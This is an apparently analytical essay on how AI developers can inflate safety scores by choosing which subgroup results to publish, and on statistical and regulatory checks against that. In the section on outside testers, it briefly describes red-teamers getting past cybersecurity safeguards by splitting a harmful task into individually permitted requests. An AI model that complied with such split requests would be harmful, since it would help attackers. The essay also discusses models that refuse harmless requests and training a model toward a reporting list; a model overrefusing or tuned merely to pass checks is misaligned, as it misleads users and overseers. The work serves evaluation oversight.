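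In Example 11, the score is the share of attributes with the value "yes", multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so every "yes" raises it by the same amount. Disclosing a share a of the attributes as "yes" raises the expected score from 1/4 to 1/4 + a/4, a gain of 12.5 points on a 100-point scale when half the attributes are disclosed. Iakovlev and Liang say the theorem fails here because "yes" is known beforehand to be good news. But measured in standard deviations between cells, the gain is a√n, the same as in the additive case with random directions. A developer does not need to know the favourable values beforehand if it can look them up in its results.

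Proposition 2 covers evaluations in which only some attributes affect the score. The gain still vanishes if there are too many relevant attributes for the developer to disclose them all and the cells they define are exchangeable. Suppose ten out of 100 attributes are relevant, with the same 10-point standard deviation and normally distributed scores. A developer that can disclose five attributes gains between 4.1 and 7.7 points, the same as if the other 90 did not exist, because disclosing an irrelevant attribute does not change any average. If it can disclose ten, it can publish the best of 1,024 independent scores and gain about 32 points, provided the scale extends that far.

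Proposition 2 does not cover the additive case. In that case, all n attributes are relevant and the developer can disclose only some of them, but the developer's gain still grows. Having many relevant attributes protects a reader only if their effects depend mostly on complicated combinations of attributes.

### What correlations reveal

A component common to all subgroups' scores adds nothing to the selection gain, because it raises the best subgroup's score and the overall average equally. The gain comes from differences between subgroups, which can be large even when subgroup scores correlate perfectly across models. If every model scores exactly 10 points lower in Arabic than in English, the correlation is 1, but a developer that publishes only the English score still gains 5 points over the average of the two.

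Correlations between subgroup scores across models measure how often a model is unusually strong on one subgroup and not on another, which is different from whether test cases that share an attribute score alike. Suppose two subgroup scores are normally distributed across models, with the same mean and standard deviation and correlation ρ. Publishing the better score instead of the average of the two then raises the reported score by an expected √((1 - ρ)/π) standard deviations. The gain is larger if one subgroup is easier for all models.

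The correlations between different kinds of safety test vary widely. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. Two benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests correlated at 0.89. But models that did well on either tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refused.

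Scores on agent benchmarks, which test models that carry out tasks with tools, are less closely correlated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks in a panel of 18 models, and did not infer a common safety factor. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.73 between models' single-turn and multi-turn scores. One model ranked third on single-turn requests and eighth on multi-turn conversations, while another rose from sixth to first.

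The table applies the formula to these figures, treating the rank correlation as an ordinary one.

| Two scores the developer could choose between | Correlation | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of refusing harmful requests | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Single-turn and multi-turn safety for adolescents | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Two agent-safety benchmarks (median) | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Refusal strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 | 0.56 |
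| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | -0.77 to -0.67 | 0.73 to 0.75 |

Sampling noise lowers measured correlations, so some of these gains would come from luck. The negative correlation in the last row lets a developer raise its reported score the most, because a very strict model has a good refusal score to publish and a very permissive one has a good score for answering harmless requests.

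Within a single kind of test, the common component can be much stronger. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings. The leading factor was 7.37 times as large as the next one, and they concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. On a second dataset the ratio was 3.31, barely above their threshold of 3.

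After allowing for each model's general safety and each prompt's difficulty, two prompts about the same type of harm had an average residual correlation of 0.027, compared with 0.004 for prompts about different types. This difference is very small, but even with unlimited prompts it would leave a category average with a standard deviation about 15% of a single response's. With 1,000 independent prompts, that figure would be 3%.

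Other results from the same study fit the independent model better. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder or easier each prompt became in each language, beyond the language's general effect. Language and type of harm explained only 8.2% of the variation in these estimates. The rest was specific to individual prompts, and most of it would cancel out in a large subgroup.

### Differences between languages

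The language that gives the best score varies by model. In Zhang and colleagues' data, GPT models often produced the most unsafe responses in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all the Grok and DeepSeek ones. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Few of the safe responses in Bengali came from a failure to understand the prompt. As in the counterexample, a developer can't be sure in advance which subgroups will score better, but can easily find out from the results.

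*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found larger differences in the opposite direction. On average, ten leading models failed on 34.5% of its adversarial prompts in English and 57.0% in Arabic. The average failure rate across its ten languages was 44.8%, so publishing only the English result would have improved the average model's score by 10.3 points. The prompts cover risks specific to each country, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of language from that of country.

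*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that the rate of safe responses varied by more than 17% across languages. Verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. This agreement figure is weaker evidence of how much a developer could gain by choosing which languages to publish than the difference in rates is. If the figure counts only prompts with the same verdict in all 12 languages, it could arise even if each language independently matched the usual verdict 84% of the time. Disagreements on individual prompts also largely cancel out in an average unless they favour the same language.

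### Differences between types of harm

A developer can raise its reported safety score much more by choosing which category of harm to publish than by choosing which language. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) scored 14 models on 43 categories of harm in four languages. Two models had perfect scores because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached them. For the other 12, the score in each model's best category was on average 40 points above its overall score, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten of them had a perfect score in at least one category. Choosing the better of the English score and the four-language average would have added only about 3 points.

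Almost all of the 40 points came from differences between categories that were similar across models. A developer that always published its score for "sowing division", whether or not it was its model's best category, would have gained 38 points on average. Eleven of the 12 models scored at least 94 in that category, while none scored above 21 on automated decision-making. But the benchmark used only eight prompts for each specific risk, so a few unusually easy or hard prompts may explain some categories' scores. All the models received the same prompts, so agreement between models cannot rule this out.

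The differences were smaller in the data from Zhang and colleagues, where the rate of safe responses ranged from 86.5% for child abuse to 97.8% for requests for personal information, which was 6.8 points above the average of all 18 categories. The configurations agreed only partly on which categories were hardest, with an average rank correlation between pairs of about 0.46, calculated from the paper's measure of agreement. Some of the differences are therefore stable enough to anticipate, while others are particular to a model.

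The jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues also includes results for unmodified prompts. Across eight models, 1.56% of responses about violent crimes were unsafe, compared with 20.31% for sexual content and 11.08% overall. Publishing only the result for violent crimes would have improved the average model's score by 9.5 points. With 24 prompts per category, it is hard to tell how much of that improvement is due to chance. Chance alone would produce an improvement of about 3.6 points if all 192 responses in a category were independent, but about 10 points if the models always failed on the same prompts.

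### Differences between short and long conversations

Of the three attributes, conversation length has the most consistent effect. For ten models designed to play characters, *CompanionSafe* (2026) reports an average unsafe rate of 9.80% with one turn, 19.71% with three, 25.08% with five and 28.14% with seven. Eight of the ten models became steadily less safe as conversations grew longer. If the overall safety score weighted all four lengths equally, publishing only the single-turn result would raise the reported average by 10.9 percentage points.

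A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, which could explain some of this increase, but individual responses can also become less safe. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves, and found that 26.4% of first responses were unsafe, compared with 63.0% of second responses and 53.1% of third responses. One model had a lower unsafe rate than GPT-5.4 Mini on the first turn (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that began safely later became unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found a similar decline in Japanese medical conversations, where the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third.

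These benchmarks cover companionship and medical advice, where a model may be especially likely to yield as a conversation goes on, so the size of the decline may be different in other subjects. Single-turn results can also change between models without a similar change in multi-turn results. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models did, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. The safety instructions on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests in both kinds of test. If an attribute improves results at every conversation length, its main effect remains when the developer averages over length.

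## What AI developers publish

A developer usually describes a new AI model's test results twice, briefly in an announcement and at length in a system card. The announcement has room for only a few results, so the developer has to choose which to include. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just one release. For 27 of the releases, the developer mentioned no benchmarks.

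Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". The data fit that view but can't prove it, because they cover only the benchmarks that developers mentioned. Without the ones that developers ran and left out, nobody can calculate a selection gain. A benchmark can also appear only once for innocent reasons. Image models and programming models need different tests, and a benchmark released late in 2025 had little time to appear twice. The study excludes system cards, and the benchmarks that developers mentioned most, such as AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, test mathematics and science, not safety.

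System cards can give a less flattering picture than announcements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with successes, such as solving two open problems in black-hole physics and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In the system card for the same models, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", including a habit of overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

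### Bias and unequal performance

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covered system cards as well as announcements. It examined 186 reports that developers published with a model and 183 sources that appeared after release, 152 of them entirely from outsiders. It scored how well each source covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy and differences in performance between groups. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and performance differences more broadly and rigorously.

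Reuel and colleagues' sampling method explains part of that contrast. They searched for outside papers by subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so almost every paper they found covered its subject with some care, but they included a developer's report even if it never mentioned bias. The decline over time is harder to explain this way, although a change in which developers were releasing models could have contributed to it.

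Interviews with developers suggested that the gaps exist partly because companies often gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped to win customers or a regulation required them. Such a company may have no bias score to hide because it never tested its model for bias.

Transparency rankings of developers do not show which subgroup results are missing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, but Reuel and colleagues point out that it covers risk evaluations only at an aggregate level. For example, it checks whether a developer reports an evaluation of unintentional harm, and a developer could presumably pass that check with one pooled score.

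### The breakdowns in one system card

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. The table lists the card's main safety breakdowns, with the number of test items where Anthropic gives one.

| Attribute | What Anthropic publishes |
|---|---|
| Type of harm, single-turn | One rate for 16 policy areas, and separate rates for child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and elections (300 harmful and 300 harmless election prompts) |
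| Type of harm, multi-turn | A rate for each risk area tested (160 conversations for influence operations) |
| Language | One rate for all seven languages |
| Setting | Separate rates for the programming interface and claude.ai |
| Demographic group | Bias scores that pool age, race, gender, disability and other attributes |
| Political topic | Rates that pool 150 topics (1,350 pairs of prompts) |
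| Use as an agent | Separate rates for coding (61 malicious prompts, each run ten times) and for computer use (112 harmful tasks) |

The card also gives rates in each of these four single-turn categories for four earlier models. The next table compares these category rates with the overall rate, using results from the programming interface. Figures are percentages of harmless responses, except in the last column, which gives the average of the four category rates minus the overall rate, in percentage points.

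| Model | Overall | Child safety | Suicide and self-harm | Disordered eating | Elections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 99.90 | 99.30 | 95.69 | 99.67 | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 | 100 | 99.28 | 96.89 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 99.95 | 98.80 | 97.07 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 | 100 | 99.34 | 97.88 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09 | 100 | 99.67 | 97.88 | 100 | 2.3 |

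Each of the 20 category rates is higher than the same model's overall rate. A naive evaluator who saw only the four categories for Fable 5.1 would estimate its overall rate at 98.6%, about 4 points too high.

Anthropic probably did not pick its best results to publish. It reports the same four categories for every model, they are subjects of obvious public concern, and the overall rate appears in the same chapter. All five models look safer on these categories than they do overall because the categories are easier than the rest. A developer can therefore get much of the effect of picking its best results by keeping the categories it already reports, without looking at a new model's results.

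### What a pooled rate can hide

Anthropic explains the result in the weakest category but does not publish the rate. Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5 overall, and the company attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal substances. If the 16 policy areas have equal weight, a 16-point drop in one area lowers the overall rate by one point, so Fable 5.1 must have scored at least 13 points below Opus 5 on illegal substances, and no higher than about 87%. Anthropic says that it deliberately grades conservatively, and that many of the failed responses discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

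The pooled rate also limits how low an unpublished score can be. If the overall rate is A and a subgroup makes up a share w of the test cases, the subgroup's rate is at least 100 - (100 - A)/w, the value it would have if every case outside the subgroup passed. If seven languages are equally common, one could score as low as 63% on the programming interface, where the overall rate is 94.67%, but no lower than 96.7% on claude.ai, where the overall rate is 99.53%. An evaluator who assumes the worst about the missing languages would therefore penalize the programming interface result much more than the claude.ai result.

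Sampling error is not a good reason to withhold the seven language rates. The overall rate for the programming interface has a margin of error of 0.73 points. If the responses are independent and evenly divided between languages, each language's margin would be √7 times as large, or about 1.9 points. Researchers have found far larger gaps between languages on some other tests. Sampling error is a better reason to withhold the rates for the 112 combinations of language and policy area, which would each have a margin of about 7.7 points.

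Pooling is riskier for the demographic results because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The bias score is positive when a model's errors lean towards social stereotypes and negative when they lean away from them. Anthropic reports a score of -0.91% for Mythos 5.1 on questions that contain enough information to answer. A model that scored +5% on questions about age and -5% on questions about race would score zero on an equal mix of the two.

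### Poor results that developers do publish

The lowest multi-turn rates in the tables are for suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic publishes them alongside the higher single-turn rates. It does the same for child safety, where Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single-turn requests but behaved appropriately in 84% of multi-turn conversations. Both figures are for the API; on claude.ai, the multi-turn rate was 100%. There is no multi-turn rate for disordered eating. Instead, the company's experts review those conversations and describe what they found, as they did for earlier models.

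When a developer publishes results for both settings, the consumer product does not always score better. In multi-turn conversations about elections, the rate was 90% on the programming interface and 88% on claude.ai, although the difference is well within the margins of error.

Some unfavourable results appear in the opening summary, which is all that many people will read. In the summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 card, from later in September 2026, Anthropic states that the model refused malicious requests to agents at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated. It also reports that the model did worse than Opus 5 in multi-turn conversations about surveillance and influence operations, and better in those about biological weapons. A developer that wanted only to raise its score would have mentioned only the improvement on biological weapons.

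Anthropic also reports how often its models refuse harmless requests. Leaving this out would matter more than most omissions, because models that are strict about harmful requests often refuse harmless ones too. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless single-turn requests on the API and 0.34% of those on claude.ai. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests and better at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

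That overview describes the comparison in words and refers readers to the system card for more. In a separate post about the model's development, OpenAI gives a single refusal rate per model for cybersecurity jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula above, Astra's refusal rate could still be as low as 15% for a type of jailbreak that made up a tenth of the tests.

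### Changes from one release to the next

A developer can also select which results it reports by changing its tests between models. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its multi-turn test of influence operations and platform manipulation with a new one. The new test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and Anthropic says it covers everything in the old one. Under the new grading rules, partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as a failure even if the model does not complete the request. This rule is stricter, so Anthropic probably did not change the test to raise its score.

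The company also changed a test of whether attackers can get past its cybersecurity safeguards. It removed two tasks that no longer worked with its new sandbox, the isolated environment where the tests run, and added seven others. It ran the new version on Fable 5.1 and three earlier models. Rerunning the older models matters because a developer could otherwise remove tasks that its new model fails and present the higher score as progress. However, a developer that reruns older models could still choose tasks that suit the new one.

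Small tests can make two releases look more different than they are. On claude.ai, Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 100% of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Fable 5.1 did so in 94%, plus or minus 7 points. The 100% score has no margin of error, but if it is based on about 47 conversations, as Fable 5.1's API score seems to be, its Wilson interval extends down to 92%.

Mowshowitz's review of the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follows the numbering of their system card. The chapters on harmlessness and agentic safety have the same numbers as in the previous card. The alignment chapter has two sections that are not listed in the previous card's contents, one on whether the model publishes harmful content to public software registries and one on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer's list of results is clearly not fixed from one release to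 the next, although a new heading does not always mean a new test.

Developers also revise cards after publishing them. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the model's name on several charts and the description of one result. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also added a warning that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Both companies list these changes at the top of the card.

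### Reasons for leaving results out

Reuel and colleagues note that social-impact evaluations take substantial resources, which is a plausible reason for not running them. But that does not explain why a developer would withhold a breakdown of a test it has already run. Anthropic knows the language of every prompt, so calculating seven rates instead of one would take almost no effort.

Security is a better explanation for that kind of omission, since attackers can use low scores to find weaknesses. It is also the usual reason given for redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks, is public only in redacted form and includes a section on changes to the company's redaction policy. Readers can allow for a visible redaction more easily than for a missing row in a table, because they know that something was withheld.

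Another common reason for omitting results is saturation, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer tells them apart. Anthropic cited saturation to discount a result that it did publish. In a test of covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but they would have applied equally to a low score, and readers cannot tell whether the company would have raised them in that case.

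Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the biology tests for Mythos 5.2. He agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what number would have crossed it. If a developer doesn't set that number in advance, it can publish every result and still choose what to conclude from them.

Readers can't tell what a developer intended from these reasons or from their absence. When a score is missing, the developer may have disliked the result, seen no reason to publish it, or never run the test, and only its internal records could show which.

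### What developers have to report

Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Both focus on the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. The California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, but lets them redact details for reasons such as security and trade secrets. Under the EU code, developers send a full report to the regulator and may publish a shorter version. Neither requires developers to publish results for ordinary harmful requests by language or conversation length, so a developer can pool those results without breaking either set of rules.

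The EU arrangement makes selective publication riskier for the developer, because the regulator has the full report and can compare it with the public version. This comparison can reveal only omissions of results that are in the full report.

Outside testers provide another check, although the developer usually decides how to present their findings. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself and hired several organisations to attack the model's cybersecurity safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, sent over 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate failures. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in one case its policy allowed what the model had done, and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into requests that were each permitted. Readers can disagree with this conclusion because the company published the original count and its reasons, rather than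 only the number of failures left after its review. An outside auditor with access to every test result could also compare the full set with the published one, which a reader of a system card cannot do.

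## How an outsider can test a report for selection

Even without the unpublished results, a reader can ask how high the published scores would be if the developer had picked its best ones. Komiyama and Maehara built a test on this question. Their conservative p-value is the probability that the best N_P of N_A results would average at least as much as the published ones if the true average were no higher than a chosen baseline. (Their printed formula reverses the inequality, but the intended direction is clear from the text.) They presume that this probability has no simple formula and estimate it by simulation.

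### Allowing for the best results

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model averages more than 90 across all its subgroups, and the developer publishes five subgroup scores that average 97. Assume subgroup scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. An ordinary test treats the five as a random sample and gives a p-value of about 0.00005, which looks like very strong evidence. The table shows how much weaker the evidence becomes if the developer chose its five best scores from a larger pool.

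| Subgroups tested | Expected average of the best five if the true average is 90 | Conservative p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.0 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 93.0 | under 0.01 |
| 20 | 94.9 | about 0.05 |
| 50 | 96.8 | about 0.4 |
| 100 | 98.1 | about 0.9 |

The first of Komiyama and Maehara's two objections to their own test is that readers rarely know the size of the pool. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested, and a regulator could ask the same about subgroups. If the developer doesn't answer, the regulator can at least work out how large the pool would have to be to explain the result. Here, the evidence is unconvincing if the developer tested more than about 20 subgroups.

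The reader also needs to know how much subgroup scores vary. If the developer published only its best scores, they will vary less than the full set. In a large pool of normally distributed scores, for example, the standard deviation of the top tenth is only 41% of that of the whole pool. A reader who relied on the published scores would therefore underestimate how much the developer could gain by selecting.

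The second objection is that the test misses real improvements. Suppose the developer tested 50 subgroups and published five at random, and the model's true average is 96. The published scores will probably average about 96, but the best five scores from a model with a true average of 90 would average more than that. A regulator who allows for the possibility that the developer published its best five would need a published average of more than 98 to be convinced of an improvement, so an honest developer with a good model would usually fail the test.

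### Drawing new subgroups

Komiyama and Maehara prefer a test in which an inspector draws some results at random and compares their mean with the mean of the published results. If the published results are a fair sample, the two means should differ only by chance. The test statistic is z = (published mean - inspector's mean) / (s × √(1/N_P + 1/N_I)), where s is the standard deviation of a single result, N_P is the number of published results, and N_I is the number of results the inspector draws.

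Suppose the inspector draws five subgroups that average 91, while the five published ones average 97. With a standard deviation of 4 points, z = 6 / (4 × √(1/5 + 1/5)) = 2.4. A fair sample would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so this is good evidence of selection. The inspector does not need to know how many subgroups the developer tested.

Komiyama and Maehara tried the test on their comparison of two methods, where they had published the best five of 66 results. They drew five datasets at random 1,000 times, and the test detected the selection in 959 of these draws. In a simulation where the reporter published the best ten of 30 results, it detected the selection more than 90% of the time. They required the reporter in this simulation to show an improvement of more than half a standard deviation. Even with this requirement, the test recognised real improvements more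 often than the conservative p-value did.

The test is much weaker against mild selection. Publishing only the best five of ten subgroups raises the published average by about 3 points in this example. An inspector who draws five new subgroups would detect this only about 30% of the time. Even unlimited draws would raise the detection rate to only about half, because five published scores vary a good deal by chance.

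The test also loses power if the inspector has to estimate the standard deviation. If the estimate in the example were 4 points, the p-value would rise from 0.9% to 2.3%. A low p-value also shows only that the published subgroups are unusual. A developer that reports the same easy categories for every model could fail the test without having looked at its results first.

The inspector has to use the same kind of prompts and the same grading rules as the developer for the comparison to be fair. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. An inspector could easily mistake such a difference for selection.

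Running the tests can take little time and computing power when a model's weights are public. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful requests in English and five other languages. This took about two hours on one consumer computer. The study found no unsafe responses in English and some in every other language. But it used machine translation and an AI grader, and did not check how accurate the grader was in each language. The paper also cautions that such a test can measure capability instead of safety.

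### Limiting the developer's choice

Both tests check for selection after the developer has published. A regulator could instead limit what the developer can choose. The table shows how four possible measures would affect the assumption behind each of the three positions on the selection gain.

| Measure | The gain vanishes if cells are exchangeable | The gain persists if the developer chooses freely after testing | A sceptic removes the gain if they know which results exist |
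|---|---|---|---|
| List of breakdowns fixed before testing | Readers no longer need this assumption | The developer can no longer do this | Readers can see which results are missing |
| Full table of cells | Readers can check this from the table | The developer can choose only which attributes to record | Readers have all the results for those attributes |
| Worst subgroup beside the best | Readers can see how far apart the averages are | The developer has to publish its lowest score too | Readers don't have to guess the lowest score |
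| Subgroups drawn at random by an auditor | Readers no longer need this assumption | The developer no longer chooses | Readers have to trust the auditor instead |

### Lists fixed before testing

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that evaluators register a time-stamped plan before they collect data, either publicly or with a trusted third party. Evaluators could still depart from the plan if they explained why. The paper also points out that recent system cards give very little information about whether the developer ran benchmarks that it did not report. A registered list would let readers see when a result is missing. Unravelling depends on this, because sceptical readers can't assume the worst about a result if they don't know it was withheld.

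*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, applies the same idea to conclusions. Developers have to state which results would have changed their conclusion and, for full credit, whether they registered this interpretation in advance.

Researchers have begun to register AI evaluations, although the examples do not concern safety scores by subgroup. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 models and then, on 25 March 2026, registered its full protocol and rules for which future models would qualify. It later applied the protocol to six models released after that date, so nobody could have adjusted the protocol to suit their results. It treated only the first of the six as a confirmatory test and the other five as exploratory.

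Registration is still rare. None of the 635 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues collected for their evaluation cards had a link to a registered plan. However, they looked only at published material, and some plans may be private.

A developer could also run the tests secretly and register its plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could prevent this by requiring small changes to the plan, since the developer would then have to run the tests again. Plans can also change after registration. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how evaluation choices affect model rankings, logged 147 amendments to its plan. Readers can judge such changes only if the evaluator records them all, as this audit did.

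The bigger weakness is that a developer often knows beforehand which subgroups will score well. It could register an easy category in advance, such as "sowing division" on AIR-BENCH Live, and keep almost all of the gain from selection. A fixed list therefore needs to cover all the main categories, or someone other than the developer needs to write it.

### Full tables and worst scores

With a full table, readers can calculate any average themselves and see how much of the variation comes from each attribute. But each cell needs enough test cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that responds harmfully 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts without a failure. At 299 prompts per cell, a table of 448 cells would require about 134,000 prompts. For smaller test sets, a table of averages for each attribute would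 be more reliable.

Some details also need to stay private. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive datasets and jailbreak methods, according to a summary by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. Withholding them would help prevent misuse and keep test questions out of training data. A developer could usually still publish seven language scores.

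A developer could add just one number to its report, the score of its worst subgroup. Readers could then estimate the average by taking the midpoint of the best and worst scores. In the four-cell example, the best cell scored 98 and the worst 80, so the midpoint is 89, close to the true average of 90. This works well when scores are spread evenly around the average, but many safety scores are close to 100 with a few much lower, and then the midpoint would make the model look worse than it is.

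The worst score is also likely to be partly bad luck. If a model had a true pass rate of 90% in each of 50 separate subgroups, with 25 test cases in each, its lowest subgroup score would be about 75% on average. A rule requiring developers to publish their worst subgroup score would therefore need a minimum subgroup size. Otherwise, developers with more detailed breakdowns would look less safe than those with coarser ones.

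### Subgroups chosen by an auditor

Government institutes have already run an evaluation in which they, not the developers, chose the breakdowns. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages and on five types of harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. But in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak attempts. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

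Readers cannot use these results to check either developer's claims, because the institutes did not say which model was which. The results also come from a single run in each language. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Singapore's institute led the exercise and built the tools, while Kenya's annotated the Kiswahili responses but did not choose the models or define the measures.

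An auditor inside the company could also examine results the developer has not published. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The developer would need a specific reason to refuse a request for information. It could redact sensitive details from the evaluators' report, but the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to such assessments. The proposal focuses on risks from the companies' own use of AI, so an auditor would need a broader mandate to check subgroup scores. Illinois's SB 315 already requires an annual independent audit, but the auditor checks compliance with the law's own requirements.

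Readers also need to know how much freedom an auditor had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting this. The form covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors must also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each item. The average was 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection, payment and conflicts of interest.

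An audit card would help a reader learn who chose the subgroups and why. It would not show whether the auditor saw every result, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers may struggle to verify its contents. Filling one in also takes time that small auditors may not have.

### Training towards the list

If a developer knows which subgroups it will have to report, it can train its model to do well on them. Kaur argues that a good result should be evidence of safety in general "rather than of having learned to pass". Suppose a model scores 91 in each of 50 equally large subgroups, and the developer raises the scores of the five on a fixed reporting list to 97. The published average rises by 6 points, but the overall average rises only to 91.6. A reader who takes the published average for the overall one overestimates the model's safety by 5.4 points, even though the developer has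 published every score on the list.

Keeping the test cases secret solves part of this problem. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, tests models on data their developers have not seen, in an environment NIST controls. Its first tasks involve image analysis, but the same method would work for safety tests. Secret test cases would prevent a developer from training on the exact prompts, though not on similar prompts in the same language or category.

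An auditor could prevent any remaining selection by publishing a long list of possible subgroups and drawing a few at random after the developer has finished training. The developer could then raise its expected score only by raising the model's average score over the whole list.
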